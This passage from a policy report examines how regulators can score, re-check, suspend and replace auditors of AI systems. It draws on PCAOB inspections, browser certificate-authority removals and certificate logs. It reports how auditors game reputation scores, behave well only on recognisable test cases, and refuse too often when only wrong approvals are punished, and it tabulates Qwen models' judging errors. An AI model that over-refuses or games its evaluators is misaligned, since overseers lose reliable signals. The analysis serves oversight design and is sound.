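After five years, more than a third of the bad auditors still have perfect records, while more than a fifth of the good ones have had a failure. An auditor would need about 600 certificates without a failure, or 60 years of work at ten certificates a year, to show with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below one in 200.

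SIGIL's point system would hardly distinguish these two auditors. If every failure came to light, the good auditor would gain an average of 14.8 points per certificate and the bad one 14.1. If we ignore the gradual decay of scores, the good auditor would reach the maximum after about 61 certificates and the bad one after about 64. The system suits add-on skills better, because auditors vet many of them and malicious ones are common. Shen and colleagues cite a scan of 3,984 skills in which 37% had at least one security problem.

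The same arithmetic weakens the FRONTIER Act's threat to revoke licences after certain failures, because an IVO could work for decades before one happened.

### Scoring auditors on planted defects and re-checks

A regulator can learn much more about auditors by giving them cases with planted defects. Suppose a good auditor finds 80% of the defects and a poor one finds 50%. If the regulator plants 20 defects and requires auditors to find at least 14, the good auditor has a 91% chance of passing and the poor one has a 6% chance. The test takes a few weeks and separates the two better than waiting 20 years for disasters would.

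The cases must also include sound systems, since an auditor could otherwise get a perfect score by rejecting everything. Sun and colleagues similarly argue that punishing only wrong approvals encourages auditors to refuse. They had AI models judge 120 answers that people had already rated for helpfulness. Four of the models, all from the Qwen family, show the trade-off between avoiding wrong approvals and refusing too often.

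| Model | Poor answers approved (of 72) | Good answers not approved (of 48) | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 2B | 57 | 4 | 61 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 28 | 17 | 45 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 19 | 19 | 38 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 16 | 25 | 41 |

Qwen3.6 Plus is the best of the four if only wrong approvals count, but Qwen3.5 9B makes fewer mistakes overall. Qwen3.6 Plus ranks higher if a wrong approval is more than twice as harmful as a wrong refusal. A regulator therefore has to decide how much each kind of mistake matters before scoring auditors, and should publish that decision.

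If an auditor recognises a planted defect as a test, passing shows only that the auditor is competent, because a captured auditor can work carefully on test cases and leniently for its clients. Hiding the test inside a real audit is difficult because the regulator would probably need the developer's help to plant a false log entry or substitute a model with a known fault, and the developer could warn an auditor it liked.

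Re-checks of real audits measure honesty better, because the auditor has already signed its report before it learns that someone will repeat the work. They also cost more, so each auditor will have only a few results, and the regulator should avoid reading too much into them. One simple method is to treat every new auditor as if it already had eight correct results out of ten. An auditor with two correct results out of two then scores 83%, below the 94% for an auditor with 95 out of 100.

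Frontier auditors complete so few audits that the regulator should use these scores mainly to decide how closely to watch each auditor, not to rank them.

### How auditors can game their scores

An auditor can build up its score on easy cases and then use that score to sell a dishonest verdict. This can happen in SIGIL, although Shen and colleagues say its unequal gains and losses prevent it. Two correct votes on harmless skills make up for a proven bad one, so an auditor that sells every fourth vote still gains 15 points per cycle, even if all its bad votes are detected. The best defence is to give little credit for easy cases and keep separate scores for different kinds of work, so that a firm can't use its record on hiring software to win audits of biological risk. An auditor proven to have deliberately issued a false report should lose its approval, whatever its score.

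The owner can also sell the firm along with its good name. Friedman and Resnick cite research by the economist Steven Tadelis in which skilled owners sell their names to less skilled ones. Tadelis also found that the prospect of a sale gives departing owners a reason to behave well until the sale. Wiping a firm's record at every sale would remove that reason. The regulator could instead let the firm keep credit for the staff who stay, re-check its first audits under the new owner more often, and hold the seller's deposit for several years.

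An auditor with a bad record may register again under a new name. In SIGIL's 600-round simulation, the two groups of malicious auditors ended up with about 6 and 12 points. By paying a new deposit and registering again, each auditor could have returned to 100 points and increased its voting weight at least eightfold. The regulator can prevent this by checking ownership and carrying the old record over to any new firm with the same owner or senior staff. It should also keep a closed firm's deposit until the firm's last certificates can no longer be challenged.

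Groups of auditors can inflate their scores by endorsing one another, as coordinated reviewers appear to have done in the ERC-8004 registry of AI agents. The flow limits described above stop such a group from creating trust among its own members. An auditor that vouches for another should also lose some standing if that other auditor proves dishonest. When scoring an auditor that has enough re-check results, the regulator can ignore endorsements altogether.

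A hostile party can also use false complaints to damage an honest auditor. In AgentValve, an attacker could pose as a customer and leave bad feedback to use up the trust between honest agents. The system therefore makes the attacker pay honest agents first, and it limits the length of each chain. If a chain can have at most four links, each dollar the attacker pays can destroy at most three dollars of that trust. A developer that has just failed an audit has a motive to complain about the auditor, so the regulator should re-check the audit before letting the complaint affect the auditor's score.

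## Re-checking audits and removing bad auditors

The regulator should choose which audits to re-check, and should do so after the audits are finished, so that auditors can't prepare the chosen files. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the auditors of American listed companies, works this way. According to its *2026 Inspection Procedures*, an audit firm can't limit or influence the selection, which combines audits that look risky with others drawn at random.

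Random selection is worth keeping because inspectors can misjudge risk. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) covers 64 audits. Inspectors chose 48 for their risk and 12 at random, and a team studying particular topics chose the other four. All three audits with serious deficiencies came from the risk-based group. But in 2023, inspectors found serious deficiencies in nine of the 42 audits they had chosen for risk and three of the other 14, or 21% of each group.

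Suppose a regulator re-checks a random 10% of audits, and one auditor has issued 20 bad certificates. The chance that all 20 escape examination is 0.9²⁰, or 12%, so the regulator has an 88% chance of examining at least one. It may still fail to recognise a bad certificate when it sees one. If a re-check finds the fault with probability *d*, the chance of catching the auditor at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.1*d*)²⁰

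| Chance that a re-check finds the fault | 5 bad certificates | 20 bad certificates | 50 bad certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 41% | 88% | over 99% |
| 80% | 34% | 81% | 98% |
| 50% | 23% | 64% | 92% |
| 25% | 12% | 40% | 72% |

When re-checks find half of all faults, a single bad certificate has only a 5% chance of detection. In the earlier calculation, keeping an auditor honest at that rate took a $120 million penalty. Random re-checks therefore deter an auditor that routinely sells certificates much better than one that does a single favour for its biggest client. The regulator should always re-check audits of an auditor's biggest clients.

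A 10% sample also makes little sense for frontier developers. If auditors examine six of them once a year each, the regulator would re-check one audit about every 20 months. It could instead repeat a randomly chosen part of every audit. The $3 million a year set aside for re-checks in the pooled-fund example would pay for repeating a quarter of the work on all six.

### What the first auditor must keep

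PCAOB inspectors read the audit team's working papers and interview its members, but have no direct access to the client's managers or books. They can conclude that the auditor had too little evidence for its opinion, but often can't tell whether the client's accounts were wrong.

Re-checking an audit by reading its file doesn't help much if the auditor made the file up. The American securities regulator, the SEC (2024), found that staff at the accounting firm BF Borgers copied papers from earlier audits, changed the dates and presented them as new work. The papers recorded planning meetings that never took place. An inspector who saw only one year's file might have thought it was complete, but comparing it with the previous year's would have exposed the copying.

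Brundage and colleagues suggest having a separate auditor repeat the audit with the same access. To make this possible, the first auditor has to keep its test questions, the system's complete answers, its scoring rules, its interview notes and a list of everything the developer refused to provide. Under the June 2026 version of California's SB 813, which the Assembly committee analysed, inadequate documentation was itself a possible ground for removing an auditor.

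The auditor should also give the regulator a digital fingerprint of the file on the day it signs the report. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents, so the auditor can't improve its notes undetected after learning that the regulator has selected the audit. It doesn't prove that the notes were true to begin with, so the re-checker still has to repeat some tests and interviews.

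### When the model has changed

A developer may have replaced the model before a re-check begins, so it should keep a frozen copy of the version the auditor tested, along with its instructions, filters and tools. The auditor should record a fingerprint of that copy. If the developer has deleted the copy, the re-checker can examine only the audit file, and the published result should include this limitation.

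Even a frozen model won't always give the same answers. Suppose the first auditor found that a safeguard blocked 190 of 200 harmful requests. If the re-checker uses a fresh set of 200 similar requests and the safeguard blocks 186, the difference could easily be chance. If it blocks only 160, the difference is very unlikely to be chance, and the first auditor has to explain it.

The re-checker should test the current model separately. A fault that a later update introduced isn't the first auditor's mistake, but the certificate may no longer describe what customers are using. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to state the assumptions behind them and to expire automatically when an important one stops being true.

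### Who sees the result

The PCAOB gives the audit firm a chance to respond in writing, then publishes the deficiencies it found in individual audits. It names the firm but replaces its clients' names with letters. Criticisms of a firm's quality controls stay private if the firm addresses them to the PCAOB's satisfaction within 12 months.

The delay rewards firms for fixing problems, but investors rely on the firm for a year without knowing about those problems. An AI regulator could keep technical details private and still publish the auditor's name, the number of re-checks and how many the auditor failed. Hiding the clients' names would be harder to justify, because a hospital needs to know whether the failed certificate was for software it uses. The regulator should at least notify everyone who has registered as relying on that certificate.

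### Warning signs in the records

Records of past audits can help a regulator decide where to look. Every sign in the table has an innocent explanation, so it should lead to a re-check, not a penalty.

| Sign | Possible innocent explanation | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Near-identical reports | A template for standard wording | Whether test results and interview notes match too |
| Results bunched just above the pass mark | Developers stop repairing a system once it passes | Scores from the first attempt |
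| Unusually high pass rate | The auditor turns away weak applicants | Refused and withdrawn applications |
| Too few hours per audit | Software runs the routine tests | Time sheets and computing logs |
| Many clients moving to one auditor together | Their old auditor closed or raised its prices | Who recommended the new auditor |

To check for bunching, the regulator can compare the number of scores just above the pass mark with the number just below it. If the pass mark is 80% and an auditor has reported 20 scores between 79% and 81%, about half should normally be on each side. Sixteen or more would fall above the mark by chance only 0.6% of the time.

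Pass rates need more careful interpretation. The honest auditor in the earlier example passed 80% of systems, so it would pass about 40 out of 50, and 48 or more only 0.13% of the time. But if the regulator monitors 40 such auditors, there is a 5% chance that at least one will pass 48 or more by luck. An auditor may also have a high pass rate because its clients are unusually careful, so the regulator should compare it with others that audit similar systems.

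Even a very rough estimate of hours can be useful. Ten auditors who each work 220 days a year have 2,200 working days in total. If their firm issues 300 certificates a year, each certificate gets about seven days of one person's time. That may be plenty for a simple impact-ratio calculation on hiring software but far too little for a review of a developer's safety practices. BF Borgers' work appeared in more than 1,500 filings over 30 months, or over 50 a month.

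Clients sometimes change auditors at the same time because they have no choice. The SEC barred BF Borgers on 3 May 2024, and its listed clients all had to find new auditors. A group move is more suspicious if the clients leave soon after their auditor becomes stricter, or if the same software vendor sends them all to one firm. Identical reports can also point to a vendor, as in the allegations against Delve.

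Auditors will learn what regulators look for. One that sells certificates could fail a few small clients to lower its pass rate, which is another reason to keep choosing some audits to re-check at random. None of these statistics will help much with frontier auditors, because they issue too few reports.

### What PCAOB inspections have found

The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and the others at least once every three years. Its most widely quoted measure is the share of inspected audits in which the firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion. For the Big Four, the largest accounting firms, that share rose from 12% in 2020 to 26% in 2022 and 2023, then fell to 20% in 2024, according to Thomson Reuters. In 2025 it was 8%. The next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, had rates of 34% and 33%, as Flook (2026) reports. The rate for audits of brokerage firms was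 66%, according to Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

Inspectors pick difficult audits and review only parts of them, so these rates don't apply to all of a firm's work. A deficiency also doesn't mean the accounts were wrong. Still, financial auditors with decades of experience and detailed standards often sign opinions without enough evidence, and new auditors of AI systems are unlikely to do better.

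The fall to 8% has raised suspicion. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) puts the probability of such a large change happening by chance at one in 14,000. Ernst & Young's rate fell from 28% to 5% in a year. Meanwhile, the SEC, which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members. It also cut the PCAOB's 2026 budget by 9.4%, according to Newsfile's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget and Accounting Support Fee* (2026).

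The article suggests that the board may have removed findings after firms objected. Its main evidence is that the four firms' reports were dated over a span of nine weeks, when all four had the same date the year before. This evidence is thin, and the article calls the idea speculation. The 8% rate also looks less extraordinary beside the Big Four's 12% in 2020 than beside the 2022 to 2024 rates the article uses. But the law keeps the firms' objections secret, so outsiders can't tell better auditing from weaker inspection. A regulator of AI auditors could avoid this doubt by publishing how many draft findings it dropped, and why.

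The PCAOB now plans to focus on firms' quality-control systems and use reviews of individual audits mainly to confirm how those systems work, according to CFO Brew. This could suit a firm with thousands of clients, but it would be risky for small AI auditors because a dishonest firm can fake its quality-control records too. BF Borgers' audit papers, for example, falsely showed that a second reviewer had approved the work.

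### A similar body for AI

Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. It would set minimum standards, accredit auditors, inspect their work, and fine them or revoke their accreditation. A government would have final approval of the standards, but the body could pay its staff more than government salaries. It would also look for measures of audit quality that are hard to game. One candidate is how often different auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence, though auditors who all miss the same problem would also score well.

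To guard against capture, they suggest that the body have more than one source of funding and published rules on conflicts of interest. People from outside the AI and auditing industries would hold a significant share of the seats on its board, and several governments would have the power to appoint and remove board members.

The PCAOB's recent history supports the last of these most strongly. American law reserves three of the PCAOB's five board seats for people who aren't accountants, and a compulsory fee on listed companies and brokers pays for most of its budget. Audit firms therefore can't deprive it of money or choose its board members, but the SEC can, because it approves the budget and appoints the board.

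But Congress may well refuse to let foreign governments dismiss the people who oversee American auditors. The obvious alternative is to give board members secure terms, but in 2010 the Supreme Court struck down the rule that protected PCAOB members from dismissal without good cause. A multi-year budget set by law might be easier to achieve, and it would at least stop a hostile administration from suddenly cutting inspections.

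Until such a body exists, Brundage and colleagues want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for public assessments of audit quality. If AI companies provided most of the money, they would be paying both the auditors and the people who assess the auditors' work.

### How browsers remove certificate authorities

Web browser makers have more experience removing certifiers than most regulators do. When someone visits a bank's website, the browser looks for a certificate showing that the site belongs to the bank. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates, and each browser maker decides which authorities to trust.

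In 2011, hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued themselves certificates for other organisations' sites, including Google's. *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) explains why Mozilla completely removed DigiNotar from the authorities its Firefox browser trusts. DigiNotar had found some of the false certificates six weeks earlier and had not told Mozilla. DigiNotar had confirmed more than 200, but the attackers had issued others without proper records, so nobody could list them all. People were already using the false certificates. Earlier that year, another authority, Comodo, had reported a similar breach immediately, and Mozilla had blocked only the false certificates.

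The Dutch government asked Mozilla to exempt the certificates that DigiNotar issued for government websites, and Mozilla agreed. Within days, the government audited DigiNotar and withdrew its assurance that those certificates were safe, so Mozilla removed them as well.

Symantec was much bigger, and its removal was slower. Redmond Magazine's *Google To Distrust 30k HTTPS Certs in Chrome Issued by Symantec* (2017) reports that in 2017 Google accused Symantec of improperly issuing 30,000 certificates, which Symantec disputed. gHacks' *Google: timeline for distrusting all Symantec Certificates in Chrome* reports that Google's underlying complaint was that Symantec had let other organisations issue certificates without proper oversight. Chrome first stopped trusting certificates issued after 1 December 2017, then those issued before June 2016, which Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* describes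 as the most at risk. A later version stopped trusting the rest.

A certificate authority can get around a cut-off date by backdating its certificates. Mozilla's *Distrusting New WoSign and StartCom Certificates* (2016) explains that WoSign, a Chinese authority, had already done this to avoid an earlier deadline. WoSign had also secretly bought another authority, StartCom, and both denied it until Mozilla had enough evidence. Mozilla stopped trusting new certificates from either company, threatened to remove them entirely if it found more backdating, and stopped accepting audits from Ernst & Young's Hong Kong office.

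Mozilla now keeps a public list of complaints about auditors that failed to notice a certificate authority's problems. Anyone can add a complaint, according to Mozilla's *CA/Auditor Compliance*, but auditors don't have to reply. An AI regulator could run a similar list and require a reply within a month.

### A public log of AI certificates

Public certificate logs solve the backdating problem. Before issuing a certificate, an authority submits the certificate's details to several logs, and each returns a dated receipt, as agwa.name describes. Browsers refuse to load a site whose certificate has too few receipts. When Google removed two authorities, Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock, it used the receipt dates to apply the cut-off, according to Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025).

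A log of AI certificates could record each certificate's auditor, standard, scope and expiry date, the system's fingerprint, and any later suspension or withdrawal. Buyers could check whether a vendor's certificate was still valid and covered the version they were using. Researchers could spot an auditor that issued 40 certificates in a week, or one whose clients were moving to another firm. To calculate pass rates, they would also need records of failed and abandoned audits, which the register of commissioned audits described earlier would provide.

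The log would not show whether the auditor had done the work, who secretly controlled it or what it had left out. Auditors could also issue certificates without logging them, unless buyers refused to accept unlogged ones. Browsers automatically reject unlogged website certificates, but a hospital's purchasing department would have to remember to check the log.

Someone also has to read the log. Between February 2024 and August 2025, an authority called Fina issued 12 unauthorized certificates for an internet address that belongs to the network company Cloudflare. Cloudflare acknowledged in *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) that it learned of them only from outsiders' reports. Three of the certificates were still valid when *Incident Report* (Zhang, 2025) made the problem public.

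Cloudflare had a reason to object to the certificates, because criminals could have used them to impersonate it. But an AI developer benefits from an undeserved certificate, so it won't complain. A log of AI certificates therefore needs paid monitors, or rivals and researchers with enough information to challenge an entry.

### Suspension and existing certificates

A regulator should be able to suspend an auditor on good evidence of fabrication, without waiting for a full hearing. The suspension would stop the auditor from issuing new certificates. What happens to its existing certificates should depend on whether the regulator can tell the good ones from the bad. The browser makers' treatment of old certificates depended on the same thing.

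| What the regulator knows | Web precedent | Existing AI certificates |
|---|---|---|
| Some are false, and nobody can identify them | DigiNotar | Withdraw all of them immediately |
| Some groups are riskier than others | Symantec | Withdraw the riskiest first and the rest by a fixed date |
| The auditor is unreliable, but the old certificates show no particular fault | Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock | Leave them valid until they expire, and re-check a sample |

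A website can usually replace its certificate the same day, but a new AI audit may take months. If removing an auditor leaves 60 certificates to replace and the remaining auditors can do 30 extra audits a year, the last client will wait two years. The regulator should begin with the systems that could do the most harm and mark the others in the log as awaiting re-examination. A system need not be switched off just because of that mark, but buyers may want more human supervision of it in the meantime.

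### Appeals and whistleblowers

A reader of Mozilla's announcement about DigiNotar complained that Mozilla was acting as judge, jury and executioner. Mozilla's Daniel Veditz replied that DigiNotar had no right to a place in Firefox and that anyone who disagreed could use another browser. A government regulator can't give that answer, because an auditor that loses its licence may have nowhere else to work. The regulator should have a suspended auditor's case heard within weeks by people who had no part in the investigation.

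The suspension should stay in force during the appeal, and the case should normally be public. The PCAOB must keep its cases confidential until they end, and audit firms exploit this by trying to "slow roll" them, according to the SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, in National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026). If clients know about the case from the start, delay no longer protects the auditor's business.

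Employees often see fraud long before a regulator does. At BF Borgers, junior staff almost certainly knew they were changing the dates on old papers. Such employees need a way to report directly to the regulator, protection from dismissal and perhaps a reward. The SEC pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of what it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. BF Borgers and its owner agreed to pay $14 million without admitting or denying the findings. A whistleblower could receive $1.4 million to $4.2 million from a penalty of that size.

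An employee's tip may be mistaken or malicious, so the regulator should use it to choose an audit for re-checking, not as proof. This also protects the employee if the regulator regularly picks other audits at random and never explains its choices, because the auditor can't tell that a tip prompted the re-check.

### When there are only three auditors

Arthur Andersen was one of the world's five largest accounting firms when a jury convicted it in June 2002 of obstructing justice by destroying documents about Enron. It stopped auditing listed companies that summer. Most of its roughly 28,000 US employees had nothing to do with Enron. Little of the firm remained by 2005, when the Supreme Court overturned the conviction because the judge had instructed the jury incorrectly.

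Competition never recovered. In 2003, the congressional agency now called the Government Accountability Office found that the four remaining firms audited 78% of American listed companies, which accounted for 99% of listed companies' sales. In 2005, KPMG, one of the four, admitted helping wealthy clients evade taxes. A conviction might have left only three large firms. Prosecutors took $456 million and postponed the criminal charge, which they later dropped.

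A regulator of frontier AI auditors could start with only three of them. If each is fully occupied with 12 audits a year and the regulator removes one, the other two must do 18 each or some developers will go unaudited. All three auditors would know this, so the threat of exclusion, which can deter an auditor more than any fine, would have little force.

The regulator can make the threat of removal more credible by targeting part of a firm instead of all of it. Mozilla stopped accepting audits from one Ernst & Young office but not from the others. The SEC barred Benjamin Borgers personally as well as his firm, so he couldn't open another. An AI regulator could ban the people responsible, stop the firm from auditing biological risks but let it keep auditing security, or put an outside supervisor in charge of its reports.

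The regulator should also prepare in advance for removing an auditor. Auditors' employment contracts should let staff join a rival immediately if their firm loses its licence, so that the country keeps its few experts. Auditors should store their files in a form that a successor can use. The small team of government experts suggested earlier could then finish urgent audits while the remaining firms hire. None of this works if most of the firm's experts were involved in the misconduct, in which case the regulator may have to accept fewer audits for a time.

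### Those who relied on a withdrawn certificate

The SEC found that at least 75% of the filings containing BF Borgers' work failed to meet auditing standards. Companies had to consider whether their earlier reports needed correcting, but did not automatically have to amend them, as the law firm Debevoise (2024) explained. New periodic reports could not include BF Borgers' audits, according to the law firm Winston & Strawn. Companies about to sell shares to the public had to find a new auditor first. Honest clients paid for a second audit because of BF Borgers' fraud.

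Website owners were in a similar position after Symantec's removal. Google's *Distrust of the Symantec PKI* (2018) warned them that their sites would stop working properly in major browsers unless they replaced their certificates.

A withdrawn AI certificate doesn't mean that the system is dangerous. In the earlier example, 80% of all systems were sound, as were 81% of those the captured auditor passed. A buyer who learns that such an auditor certified its system should be about as confident in the system as it was before the audit. That level of confidence may be enough for software that drafts letters but not for software that reads scans.

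Buyers can limit their losses through the purchase contract. The contract can require the vendor to report any suspension or withdrawal of the certificate within a few days, pay for a new audit, and let the buyer end the contract if the system fails that audit. An insurer can ask for the same notice. In court, a buyer that relied on the certificate in good faith can argue that it acted reasonably until the withdrawal, but that argument is much weaker if the buyer kept using the system unchanged afterwards.

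People harmed by a certified AI system may never have heard of its certificate. They can claim against the developer, and in some countries against the auditor, as patients with PIP breast implants did against TÜV Rheinland. An auditor that has just lost its licence will soon run out of money, so its insurance and deposit have to remain available after it closes.
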